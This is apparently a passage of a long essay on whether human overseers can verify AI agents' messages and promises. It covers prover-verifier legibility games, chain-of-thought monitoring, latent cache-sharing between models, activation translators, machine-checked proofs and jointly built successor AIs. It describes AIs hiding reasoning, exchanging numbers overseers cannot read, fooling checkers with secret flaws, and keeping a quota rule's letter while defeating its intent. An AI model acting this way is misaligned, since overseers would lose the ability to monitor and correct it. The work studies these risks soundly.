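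Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who said in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at attacking cryptography, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms and can test the new ones first. Green said this would not hold if AI breaks all the hard problems, or if we live in "Minicrypt", a possible world in which hard-to-reverse functions exist but public-key encryption does not. The colouring protocol would survive in Minicrypt, because commitments need only hard-to-reverse functions.

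A weakness that nobody announces is more dangerous to H. If A discovers one and keeps it secret, A can produce false certificates that H's checker accepts. B has roughly A's abilities and may have found the same weakness, in which case it would know to refuse the certificate, but H would see a proof that appears valid.

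## What models write and send to each other

AI agents today mostly exchange text, which H can read, and seldom exchange proofs or cryptographic certificates. But a model writing for another model may stop writing in a way that people can follow, and some researchers have let models send each other internal numbers instead of words. Experiments on both kinds of message give the most direct evidence so far on whether messages that suit B would also suit H.

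### Writing for a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right.

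The researchers gave paid judges 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The judges were reliable on solutions from before the training, but slower and less accurate on later ones. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model often got wrong, where a judge is most useful.

To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between a large model that writes solutions, the prover, and a much smaller one that scores how convincing they are, the verifier. A prompt tells the prover which of two roles to play. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do. Each round has four steps:

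1. The researchers train a fresh verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from earlier provers, so that it learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover receives a problem and a role and writes a batch of solutions. A program checks the final answers, and the verifier scores the solutions.
3. The prover learns from a reward. A solution that convinces the verifier less than the batch average earns a penalty in either role. A more convincing one earns a reward if it suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and a penalty if it doesn't.
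4. The round ends when the sneaky role's wrong solutions convince the verifier as well as the helpful role's right ones. The new solutions then go into the training data for the next verifier.

Each verifier has seen the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers, so the sneaky role has to find new tricks. In early rounds, its solutions contained several obvious mistakes. In later rounds, the flaws became small and local, such as translating a phrase in the question into the wrong equation.

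People benefited from this training even though the prover was writing for a small model, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues. The judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful role's solutions from one round to the next. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. Deception seemed to carry over to people too, since the judges caught fewer of the sneaky role's errors in later rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers consider flawed.

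The helpful prover wrote readable solutions but got fewer problems right than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. Letting one model solve the problem by any method and having a second write up the solution might avoid the loss. H could then check the answer but wouldn't learn how the first model found it. Similarly, in the quota deal, A could choose an amount for different reasons and then send H a clear calculation showing that its request is below half.

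The experiment used one set of easy problems with known answers. The prover had also trained on mathematics written by people before the game began, so the game only had to preserve a human style of writing. Getting readable text from a model that had never written that way is probably harder, and the experiment did not test whether the same pressure would do it.

### A checker as strong as the writer

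The same study also varied the size of the verifier, which says more about A and B than the main result does:

| Verifier's training compute, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training and a weak prover whose solutions were hard to read |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | A verifier that became harder to fool over the rounds |
| Equal | A strong prover whose solutions were hard to read, and a verifier that did not become harder to fool |

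A and B have roughly equal abilities, so the last row is closest to their situation. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they chose poor training settings for the largest and smallest verifiers, but they suspect that a sneaky prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. A simpler explanation for the worse writing may be that a strong reader can follow a solution that skips steps or wanders, so the writer has less reason to write plainly.

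In another version, the prover had no roles and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. The verifiers became harder to fool, but the judges' accuracy didn't change significantly from round to round. This was also a pilot study with design problems. If the result holds up, a verifier can get better at checking text without the text becoming any clearer to people.

A third version prioritized being right or wrong, depending on the role, over being convincing. Training went less well, and the researchers guess that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without judging the mathematics. B could likewise come to trust partners because they write the way honest ones usually do.

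H could apply the main result by requiring every message from A to B to also convince a small model. A and B wouldn't choose this on their own, because B doesn't need the extra clarity and A would incur the tax. The small model would also need training against deliberate attempts to fool it, as in the game, which requires someone to know which of A's claims are true.

### Reasoning that stays off the page

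Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model plans to cheat, a human overseer might catch the plan there. This works as long as the model needs to write its reasoning down.

Writing out steps seems to replace some of the reasoning a model would otherwise do internally. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed the ten most active word-like concepts at each point inside a Claude model. The model could still classify text, but it could no longer answer questions that take several steps. On maths problems, it did far better when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

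Newer models depend less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The missing reasoning may be the part that an auditor most wants. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions that included a line of code rewarding even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, so its reply was easy to read but didn't explain the choice.

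When another AI and a human overseer see only the text a model writes, the AI has no advantage over the human here. The AI could do better if the model shared the numbers inside its network, and exchanging such numbers already works between small models.

### Passing numbers in place of words

*Latent communication* means that models exchange internal numerical states instead of words. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that passes on what a model stores as it reads. For every token, a language model computes two lists of numbers at each layer, called keys and values. It keeps them in a cache as a record of the text so far and uses them to generate each new token.

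Fu and colleagues call the model that supplies its notes the sharer and the one that uses them the receiver. For each question, the system works like this:

1. Both models read the question, and each fills its own cache.
2. The system lines the caches up. The models may split words into tokens differently, so it finds the sharer's token that best covers each of the receiver's. It matches the last layers of the two models first and works backwards.
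3. At each layer, a small network called a fuser takes both caches and calculates an adjustment, which it adds to the receiver's cache. A learned switch can turn the adjustment off at layers where it does harm.
4. The receiver writes its answer from the adjusted cache.

The researchers trained only the fuser, using 500,000 examples from a general collection. They tested pairs of models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of exam-style questions. Average accuracy was 6.4% to 14.2% higher than that of the individual models, and about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than when the sharer wrote the receiver a note about the question. Answers also came 2.5 times as fast, on average, as they did with written notes.

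Most of the saving comes from the note that the sharer no longer has to write. These are the times for one pair of very small models, in milliseconds:

| Step | With a written note | With caches |
|---|---|---|
| Sharer reads the question | 21 | 20 |
| Sharer writes the note | 1,312 | 0 |
| Fuser combines the caches | – | 90 |
| Receiver reads | 32 | 27 |
| Receiver answers | 231 | 308 |
| Total | 1,596 | 445 |

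The gain in speed looks more likely to last than the gain in accuracy. The fuser had half a million training examples, while the written exchange relied on prompts alone, and models this small write poor notes. Stronger models, or models trained to write for each other, might close much of the accuracy gap, but they would still have to produce their notes one token at a time.

A cache can also carry information that doesn't appear in the text. In a preliminary test, a model scored 58.4% on a set of questions, and 63.4% when it first read some worked examples. The researchers then let it read the examples and the question, but deleted the examples' part of the cache before it answered, and it still scored 62.3%. Reading the examples had changed the numbers stored for the question, and those changes carried nearly four-fifths of the benefit. Someone who saw only the question couldn't tell that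 the model had read the examples.

The zero in the table means that the sharer writes nothing, so H can record the numbers that pass between the models but has no message to read. H could also ask A to send a written version, but would then need a way to tell whether it matches the numbers.

This channel might be a poor choice for the quota deal between A and B. The promise "I will take 40%" loses nothing when sent as text, and B can quote it later if A breaks it, which B couldn't do with a cache. Training the fuser also requires running both networks and adjusting the fuser according to the receiver's errors, so someone needs access to the internals of both, which rival companies would be reluctant to give. And B can read a written claim and reject it, whereas an adjusted cache changes what B has to work with before B can question it.

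These objections are much weaker when one company owns both agents. The channel therefore seems more likely to spread first within one owner's systems, where the agents have a lot of context to share and little reason to distrust each other. An outside auditor of such a system would have less to read than an auditor watching A and B bargain.

### Turning the numbers back into words

If models do exchange numbers, H needs a translator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one for *activations*, the numbers that a network computes at each layer. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first reads an activation and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They reward the pair during training when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

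That reward doesn't depend on whether people can read the text. During training, only another copy of the same model reads the description, so this is a second experiment in how writing changes when the reader is a machine. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising the copy that writes the descriptions for drifting too far.

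With that start, the descriptions stayed readable, though the writing got steadily worse during training. Paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the second copy relied mostly on the words' ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably make the text unreadable. As in the game between prover and verifier, people could read the results largely because the model started from a style that people use, and a machine reader as strong as the writer did little to preserve that style.

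People do learn something about the model from the descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to say "mouse", converted it back into numbers and used the difference to alter the activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a different ending, most often "mouse" or "house". In another case, an early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to a question in English. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

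Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test. The company had trained a model to have a hidden motive, and an auditor had to find it without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the plain-language descriptions, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The auditor was an AI agent, so even in this test the main reader of the descriptions was a machine.

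The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Themes were more reliable than specifics, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. So H might trust a claim that A is thinking about the shared budget, but should be wary of a claim that A plans to take 55%. H can check a claim about the passage against its text, but has no similar record of what A intends.

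The amount of text it produces also limits the method. If each description takes 300 tokens, describing every token of a 1,000-token message produces 300,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels. This translator also works on activations from a single layer, while the cache that Fu and colleagues pass between models holds keys and values from every layer, so H would need a different translator to read it.

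An auditor with a specific worry might prefer to ask a question about it. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, so H could ask whether A expects to exceed its half. But the answering model can guess from the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar models, rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10%, and some answers were confidently stated but made up.

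Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which was used in the experiment on suppressed concepts, produces a list of words rather than a description. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it estimates which pattern of activity makes the model more likely to say that word later. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, about 25 of these patterns are active at a time in the middle layers, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

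Much of the model's reasoning depends on that small share. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model answers 8. It answered 6 when the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". Across 50 such questions, swaps redirected 54% to 70% of the answers. In a related test, the researchers split the pattern for an intermediate step into the part that the lens can translate into words and the rest. Swapping the first part changed 61% of answers, even though it was much smaller than the rest, which changed 28% when swapped.

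Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version of the lens that sorts activations into groups and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. This version picks out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Neither version is likely to catch everything, because well-practised behaviour may not pass through these concepts. If A had cheated on quotas thousands of times in training, it might do so again without any telltale word becoming active.

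Lindsey reported in a December 2026 update that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly at a full account of how networks work, now prioritizes research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and the company already runs monitors based on it, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

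*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. It disputes the usual view that networks fold unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, so that researchers need a second network to untangle them. Cammarata attributes the best-known evidence for that view to ordinary design faults in an early image model. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer made sense to people, but 99% to 100% did after later design improvements, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, following a plan that involves millions of neurons would take much more than understanding each one.

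### Whether people can share a model's concepts

Translating a model's concepts into words requires words that fit them. If capable models settle on the same concepts, and people have those concepts too, H has a good chance of following what A and B send each other. The best-known argument for the first condition is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, even across different designs and between text and images, because they are all approximating the same world.

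Researchers test this by giving two models the same items and comparing their internal representations. Suppose the items are an owl, a hawk, a truck and a bus. Both models may place the two birds nearest each other and the two vehicles nearest each other, but one may place the birds much farther from the vehicles than the other does. A measure that counts shared nearest neighbours will show perfect agreement, while one that compares all the distances will show that the models differ.

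Larger models can score as more similar simply because of their size, or because they have more layers in which to find a match, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts. Gröger and colleagues raised this problem in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They shuffled the data to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance, then corrected for it. The trend towards agreement on neighbours survived, but the trend in measures of overall similarity largely vanished.

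*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that the correction can itself remove the trend when applied to the best score over many layers. Whether models converge overall is therefore an open question again, but the finding that they agree on neighbours has held up. For H, that would mean models tend to agree on which things are similar but may still arrange them differently overall. The translated descriptions have a similar weakness, in that their themes are mostly right but their details are often wrong, although nobody has shown that the two are connected.

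Models can also represent an input similarly but reason about it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found this pattern in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their representations were most similar for hard questions that they got wrong. Untrained networks with random parameters scored 0.864 on CKA, a standard measure of similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612. The study concludes that training makes models less alike. But Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is one of several measures that give inflated scores, so the high score for random networks may be due as much to CKA as to the lack of training.

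*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds the evidence for convergence much stronger, calling it "overwhelming". It counts similarities between models and the human brain as part of that evidence, but concedes that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging towards. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains share the same picture of the world as models, then larger models and models trained on images as well as text should match brain recordings more closely. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the apparent agreement may be chance correlation, and says a stronger test would look at how a model uses a representation to carry out a task.

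B can learn to use a partner's concepts from training data, whether or not this argument is settled. In the work on caches, the stored numbers of two models from the same family looked nothing alike, but a small trained network could convert one model's numbers into a form that fitted among the other's. The converted numbers covered only part of the second model's range, and different models got different questions right, so each seemed to know things the other didn't. A person can't use such a network and has to learn new concepts from words or examples.

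Chess offers some evidence that people can learn new concepts from an AI. Language models learn most of what they know from people, so some overlap with human concepts is expected. But AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero that appeared to go beyond existing chess knowledge, and to find positions that illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and got better at solving others of the same kind.

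So people can learn a concept that is new to humans. But these four were among the best chess players in the world, and they already shared the game's board and rules with the machine. The researchers also selected positions to teach one idea at a time, with AlphaZero's superhuman play as a guide to the right move. To learn a concept from A's planning in the same way, H would need a comparable set of cases and a reliable source of right answers other than A.

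## Relying on a proof that no person can read

H may not need to share A's concepts if H can check a proof about what A will do. Checking a proof is different from understanding it, even for people. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985, as a new graduate student in computer science, working through every step of a handwritten proof. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and he had none to give. He could vouch for each step, but it took him years, and a different proof, to understand the result.

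### Checking without redoing the work

Suppose A multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), P and Q, each 1,000 by 1,000, and reports the product R. Every one of the million entries in R is a sum of 1,000 products, so H would need about a billion multiplications to recompute it by the standard method. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test in 1977:

1. H picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones.
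2. H multiplies Q by r, then multiplies P by the result.
3. H multiplies R by r and compares the two final lists.

If R is correct, the lists always match. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications, so each round takes three million.

In a small case, P has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and Q has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but A reports 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and H misses the error. With r = (0, 1), they give (22, 50) and (22, 51), and H catches it. Two of the four possible lists expose the error.

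At least half of the possible lists expose any given error. If R has a wrong entry in some column, and every bit of r except the one for that column is fixed, switching that bit changes the two results by different amounts, so they can match for at most one of its two values. After 20 rounds, H has done about 60 million multiplications and misses an error with probability under one in a million. H must choose the bits after A reports R, because otherwise A could prepare an error that those bits miss.

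H doesn't learn how A found the product, and A could have used a method that no person knows. The sumcheck method, used in many zero-knowledge certificates, also relies on such random checks.

### A small program to trust

Most claims about an AI aren't about matrix products, so H needs a more general method, such as checking formal proofs with Lean. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Hales (2026) explains that Lean checks proofs down to the basic rules of logic, such as the rule that "P" and "if P then Q" together give "Q". Each step must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by one of these rules, so checking a proof doesn't require understanding the argument as a whole.

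A proof checker can be very short. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points to a checker for the proof language Metamath that has 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. H could read the whole program in an afternoon.

Lean's trusted part, the kernel, can itself have bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people found few serious ones for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026 and the number found spiked briefly. Some people feared that an AI would exploit a bug instead of producing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has seen this only from AIs that someone had asked to try.

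Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. To get a false proof past several of them, A would need a flaw in each. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker that has itself been proved never to accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent and still depends on the computer that runs the checker, but it leaves A far fewer ways to hide a mistake.

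H also has to be careful about how it opens a proof, because Lean's source files can run code on the reader's machine. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he opened it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. His machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard describes this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. So checking a proof can take much less work than finding it and still be too much for an ordinary computer.

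### The case for not needing to understand

Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, base a plan for controlling powerful AI on the difference between finding a proof and checking one. An AI can't prove a falsehood, however intelligent it is, so a valid proof from a hostile AI is as reliable as one from a friendly AI. People can therefore require an AI that nobody understands to attach a proof to every action it proposes.

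In the quota deal, the gate on A's requests would run a small checker and refuse any request without a valid proof that granting it keeps A within its half.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to go much further than a gate. AI would discover useful methods, then rewrite them as ordinary code that comes with a proof that it is safe. Powerful chips would run only code with such a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of these programs won't be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. In their view, networks are valuable because they learn well, but ordinary code can carry out the methods they find just as efficiently.

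That last step is very uncertain. Nobody has turned the abilities of a leading language model into code that a person or a machine can verify, and the compact proofs described earlier gave no guarantee even for a tiny story-writing model. Proofs about single actions require much less of A and look far more achievable.

They also argue that proof is the only safe path. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find it. This is right in principle, because a complete list of a machine's states would amount to a proof, but the list could be too long for anyone to write down. A system can be safe even when nobody has a proof, so a missing proof is a reason for caution, not evidence of a flaw.

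Others had doubted the idea before this plan appeared. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objected that a proof about a real machine assumes current theories of physics and could become irrelevant when those theories change. He also suspected that any design simple enough to prove safe would need an impossible amount of computing power.

The quota deal is unlikely to fail because of new physics, but it could fail because someone tampers with the hardware. A proof about a program assumes that the chip runs it correctly, and someone who overheats the chip can make it miscalculate. Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that detect tampering and erase their secret keys. This would help, though H would then be relying on the sensors to detect the tampering.

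The plan leaves people in charge of the specification, with help from AI. H no longer has to understand A, but does have to say exactly what A must never do.

### A rule that A can keep to the letter

Suppose A and B share 100 processors, which gives them 2,400 processor-hours a day. H decides that A may use at most half. If a(t) is the number of processors A uses in hour t, H's specification is

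```
a(1) + a(2) + ... + a(24) ≤ 1,200
```

A supplies a valid proof that it will always meet this. It then takes all 100 processors from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. every day, and B can't run anything during working hours. H can repair the rule, but each repair leaves another gap:

| Rule for A | What A can still do |
|---|---|
| At most 1,200 processor-hours a day | Take every processor for 12 hours |
| At most 50 processors at any moment | Take the 50 with most of the memory |
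| At most half the processors and half the memory at any moment | Pay another agent, C, to do A's work under C's name |

H could find the first two gaps by thinking about the machines. To close the third, H has to define what counts as A's work when someone else runs it. That depends on an agreement between A and C that no meter records.

Harm is harder still to define. In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, an AI designs molecules only if they are provably safe for humans, which would require an exact definition of what is safe for a human body. A thief with a stolen password would satisfy even a rule they call quite easy to specify, that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

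People don't have to get a specification right at the first attempt, though. Before anyone looks for a proof, H can write out a few imaginary days and check which ones the rule allows. A day in which A takes every processor for 12 hours would expose the first gap. H can also ask for a proof that the rule implies something H cares about, such as that B can always get 50 processors. The daily total doesn't imply this, but the second rule does, provided the processors work and nobody else takes them.

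Engineers can also build specifications in layers. In the quota deal, H's rule would be at the top, followed by the program that hands out processors, the operating system, and a description of the chip. Each layer has its own specification, which the layer above relies on. If engineers prove the whole stack together, a mistake in a middle specification can't silently break H's rule, because the proof would fail where the layers meet. H only has to read the top rule and the assumptions about the chip, so machines could write everything in between in a language that no person knows.

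This is the best answer to the objection, because the amount H has to read can stay small while the system grows. But it doesn't protect H from a bad rule at the top. Even with a flawless proof of the whole stack, A could still take every processor until 8 p.m. An automated factory could provably make the right product and still leak toxic fumes if nobody had written a rule against it.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

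Mathematicians have argued for 50 years about whether to accept proofs that they can't read. The four-colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by first showing that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand. That was too many for a person to check by hand, so they used a computer to show, one arrangement at a time, that no such map could contain any of them.

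The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go over all of it and be convinced. Anyone who accepted the new theorem was relying partly on evidence that a computer had worked properly, as a scientist relies on an instrument.

Formal proof has since weakened the worry. Hales lists the four-colour theorem among the results that have been formalised. Readers still can't survey the argument, but they no longer have to trust a program written for that one problem, because they can use a general checker that many people have tested on many other proofs.

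In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that if you colour each whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, will be all one colour. You can avoid this if you colour only the numbers up to 7,824. The proof took a supercomputer about two days and filled almost 200 terabytes, or about 100 billion pages at 2,000 characters a page.

A program can check the whole proof, so the answer isn't in serious doubt. But the proof doesn't show people why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number, and it doesn't help them solve the problem for three colours. H would have the same trouble with such a proof about A. If the companies cut A's share from a half to 40%, H couldn't tell from the old proof whether A would still keep its promise. H would need a new proof, which would be a serious problem unless AIs could produce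 one quickly, say in an hour.

### Digesting the proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems produced important proofs faster than people could read them, and mathematicians have started to call the work of understanding them "digestion". Digestion took only days in the case of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis said that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. In October, OpenAI announced an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, along with a Lean proof.

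Two days later, Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted proofs that were simpler because they didn't aim for the fastest algorithm. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that needs no outside results. AI helped people understand this result, which AI had also found. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas were their own but that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and write up the proof.

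The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been much harder to understand. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. A written version runs to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

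Checking the proof took a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reported that dozens of people had compiled the files and that several proof checkers had accepted the proof. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement. The checkers worked from an exported copy that couldn't run any code hidden in the source. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded that one checker took under 28 minutes.

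Sutherland used Claude Code to run these checks, so Claude helped both find and check the proof. This matters little when anyone can repeat the checks and many people have. H should be more careful with a certificate about A if the only people to check it used tools from A's developer.

Mathematicians were then sure of a theorem they couldn't explain. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that day's three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them and put this one last.

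According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic soon made the proof much shorter, working with Claude to cut it to about 76,000 lines in five days. They also published an edition meant for readers, which is about four times as long, at roughly 300,000 lines. So if two AIs pushed each other to write shorter proofs, that wouldn't necessarily help H.

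People also worked out the overall plan of the argument quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three parts:

1. Certain sums over prime numbers stay below a limit throughout long stretches of the number line, however far out one looks.
2. A zero to the right of the special line would be incompatible with that limit.
3. The function has a symmetry that then rules out zeros on the left too.

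The last two parts use methods that mathematicians understand well, and the difficulty is in the first. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the first part to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves the key bound unproved. Hundreds of mathematicians attended a lecture on the proof in Cambridge on December 1 (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Less than two weeks after the announcement, people could say what the hard step achieves but had no complete, readable account of why it works.

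De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that something like this isn't a proof, because a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. That may be a good account of what mathematicians want from their work. But H wants to know whether A will stay within its half, and a machine-checked proof is better evidence of that than an intelligible argument with a gap. Mathematicians have also long relied on results they haven't understood. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs in his own field and trusted the people who had read them.

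### What mathematicians have that H lacks

The checks on the Riemann hypothesis went quickly because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. According to Hales, the library has over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. H has no such library for words like "harm" or "control".

Even mathematicians struggle to check a formal statement when Mathlib lacks the right definitions. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind the statement take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the list's 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had described the wrong group,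 the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the statement would be false and so impossible to prove.

H can't reason this way about A. The mistakes in the quota rules all made them too weak, and a weaker rule is easier to prove. So if A proved the rule, H would learn nothing about whether it was the right one.

Mathematicians also have less reason than H to suspect a trick in the wording. Few people would gain from a misreading of the Riemann hypothesis, and enough people read a famous theorem to expose a trick. A gains computing time if H overlooks a gap in the rule, which A may have helped to draft and which H might be the only person ever to read. A theorem also stays the same, but A's owner could replace A next week, and H would have to start again.

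Mismatches happen even when no one is trying to deceive. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw a paper with a successful check could easily have assumed so.

H would face this problem if A sent a readable explanation along with its proof, because the checker confirms only the proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid flow doesn't correspond to the argument in its written paper. They also argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation is harder, in a technical sense, than the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. People can still compare a particular text with a particular proof, but only if they can read both.

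A could make the comparison easier by writing its explanation as a chain of short formal statements, each with a machine-checked proof that it follows from the ones before. H would read only the statements, and the checker would verify the proofs. If no statement in the chain mentioned the time of day, H might notice that the rule didn't either. The guide to the architecture of the Riemann proof is a step toward this, since it links each part of the argument to the Lean code and marks which parts the checkers have confirmed separately.

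## Jointly built successors and what people can still check

A proof about A holds only until A's owner replaces A. A and B could avoid this problem by jointly building a new AI, J, and handing it everything they have. J would hold the whole computing budget and share it out as agreed, and neither A nor B would remain to cheat. H has more at stake here than in any promise about a quota, because this deal may be irreversible.

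### Watching the construction

In the 2008 post comparing trading with merging, Dai gave a practical reason to prefer this kind of deal. Each AI only has to confirm, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed goals. Dai thought this looked much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

When an AI already exists, A can show B any program, so B has to rule out a second program hidden behind the first, or a chip that doesn't work as labelled. If A and B build J together, B can help choose the parts, watch the program being installed and check that nothing else is added.

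A later online discussion named the technique *secure joint construction*. It has four steps:

1. A and B bargain until they agree on J's program.
2. They build J in a place that both can watch.
3. They transfer their money, data and computing time to J.
4. A and B shut down.

A rule in J's program can make step 3 safe for whoever hands over their resources first. If only A has handed over its resources, J acts exactly as A would have acted, and likewise for B. J carries out the compromise once it holds both sets, so A loses nothing by going first.

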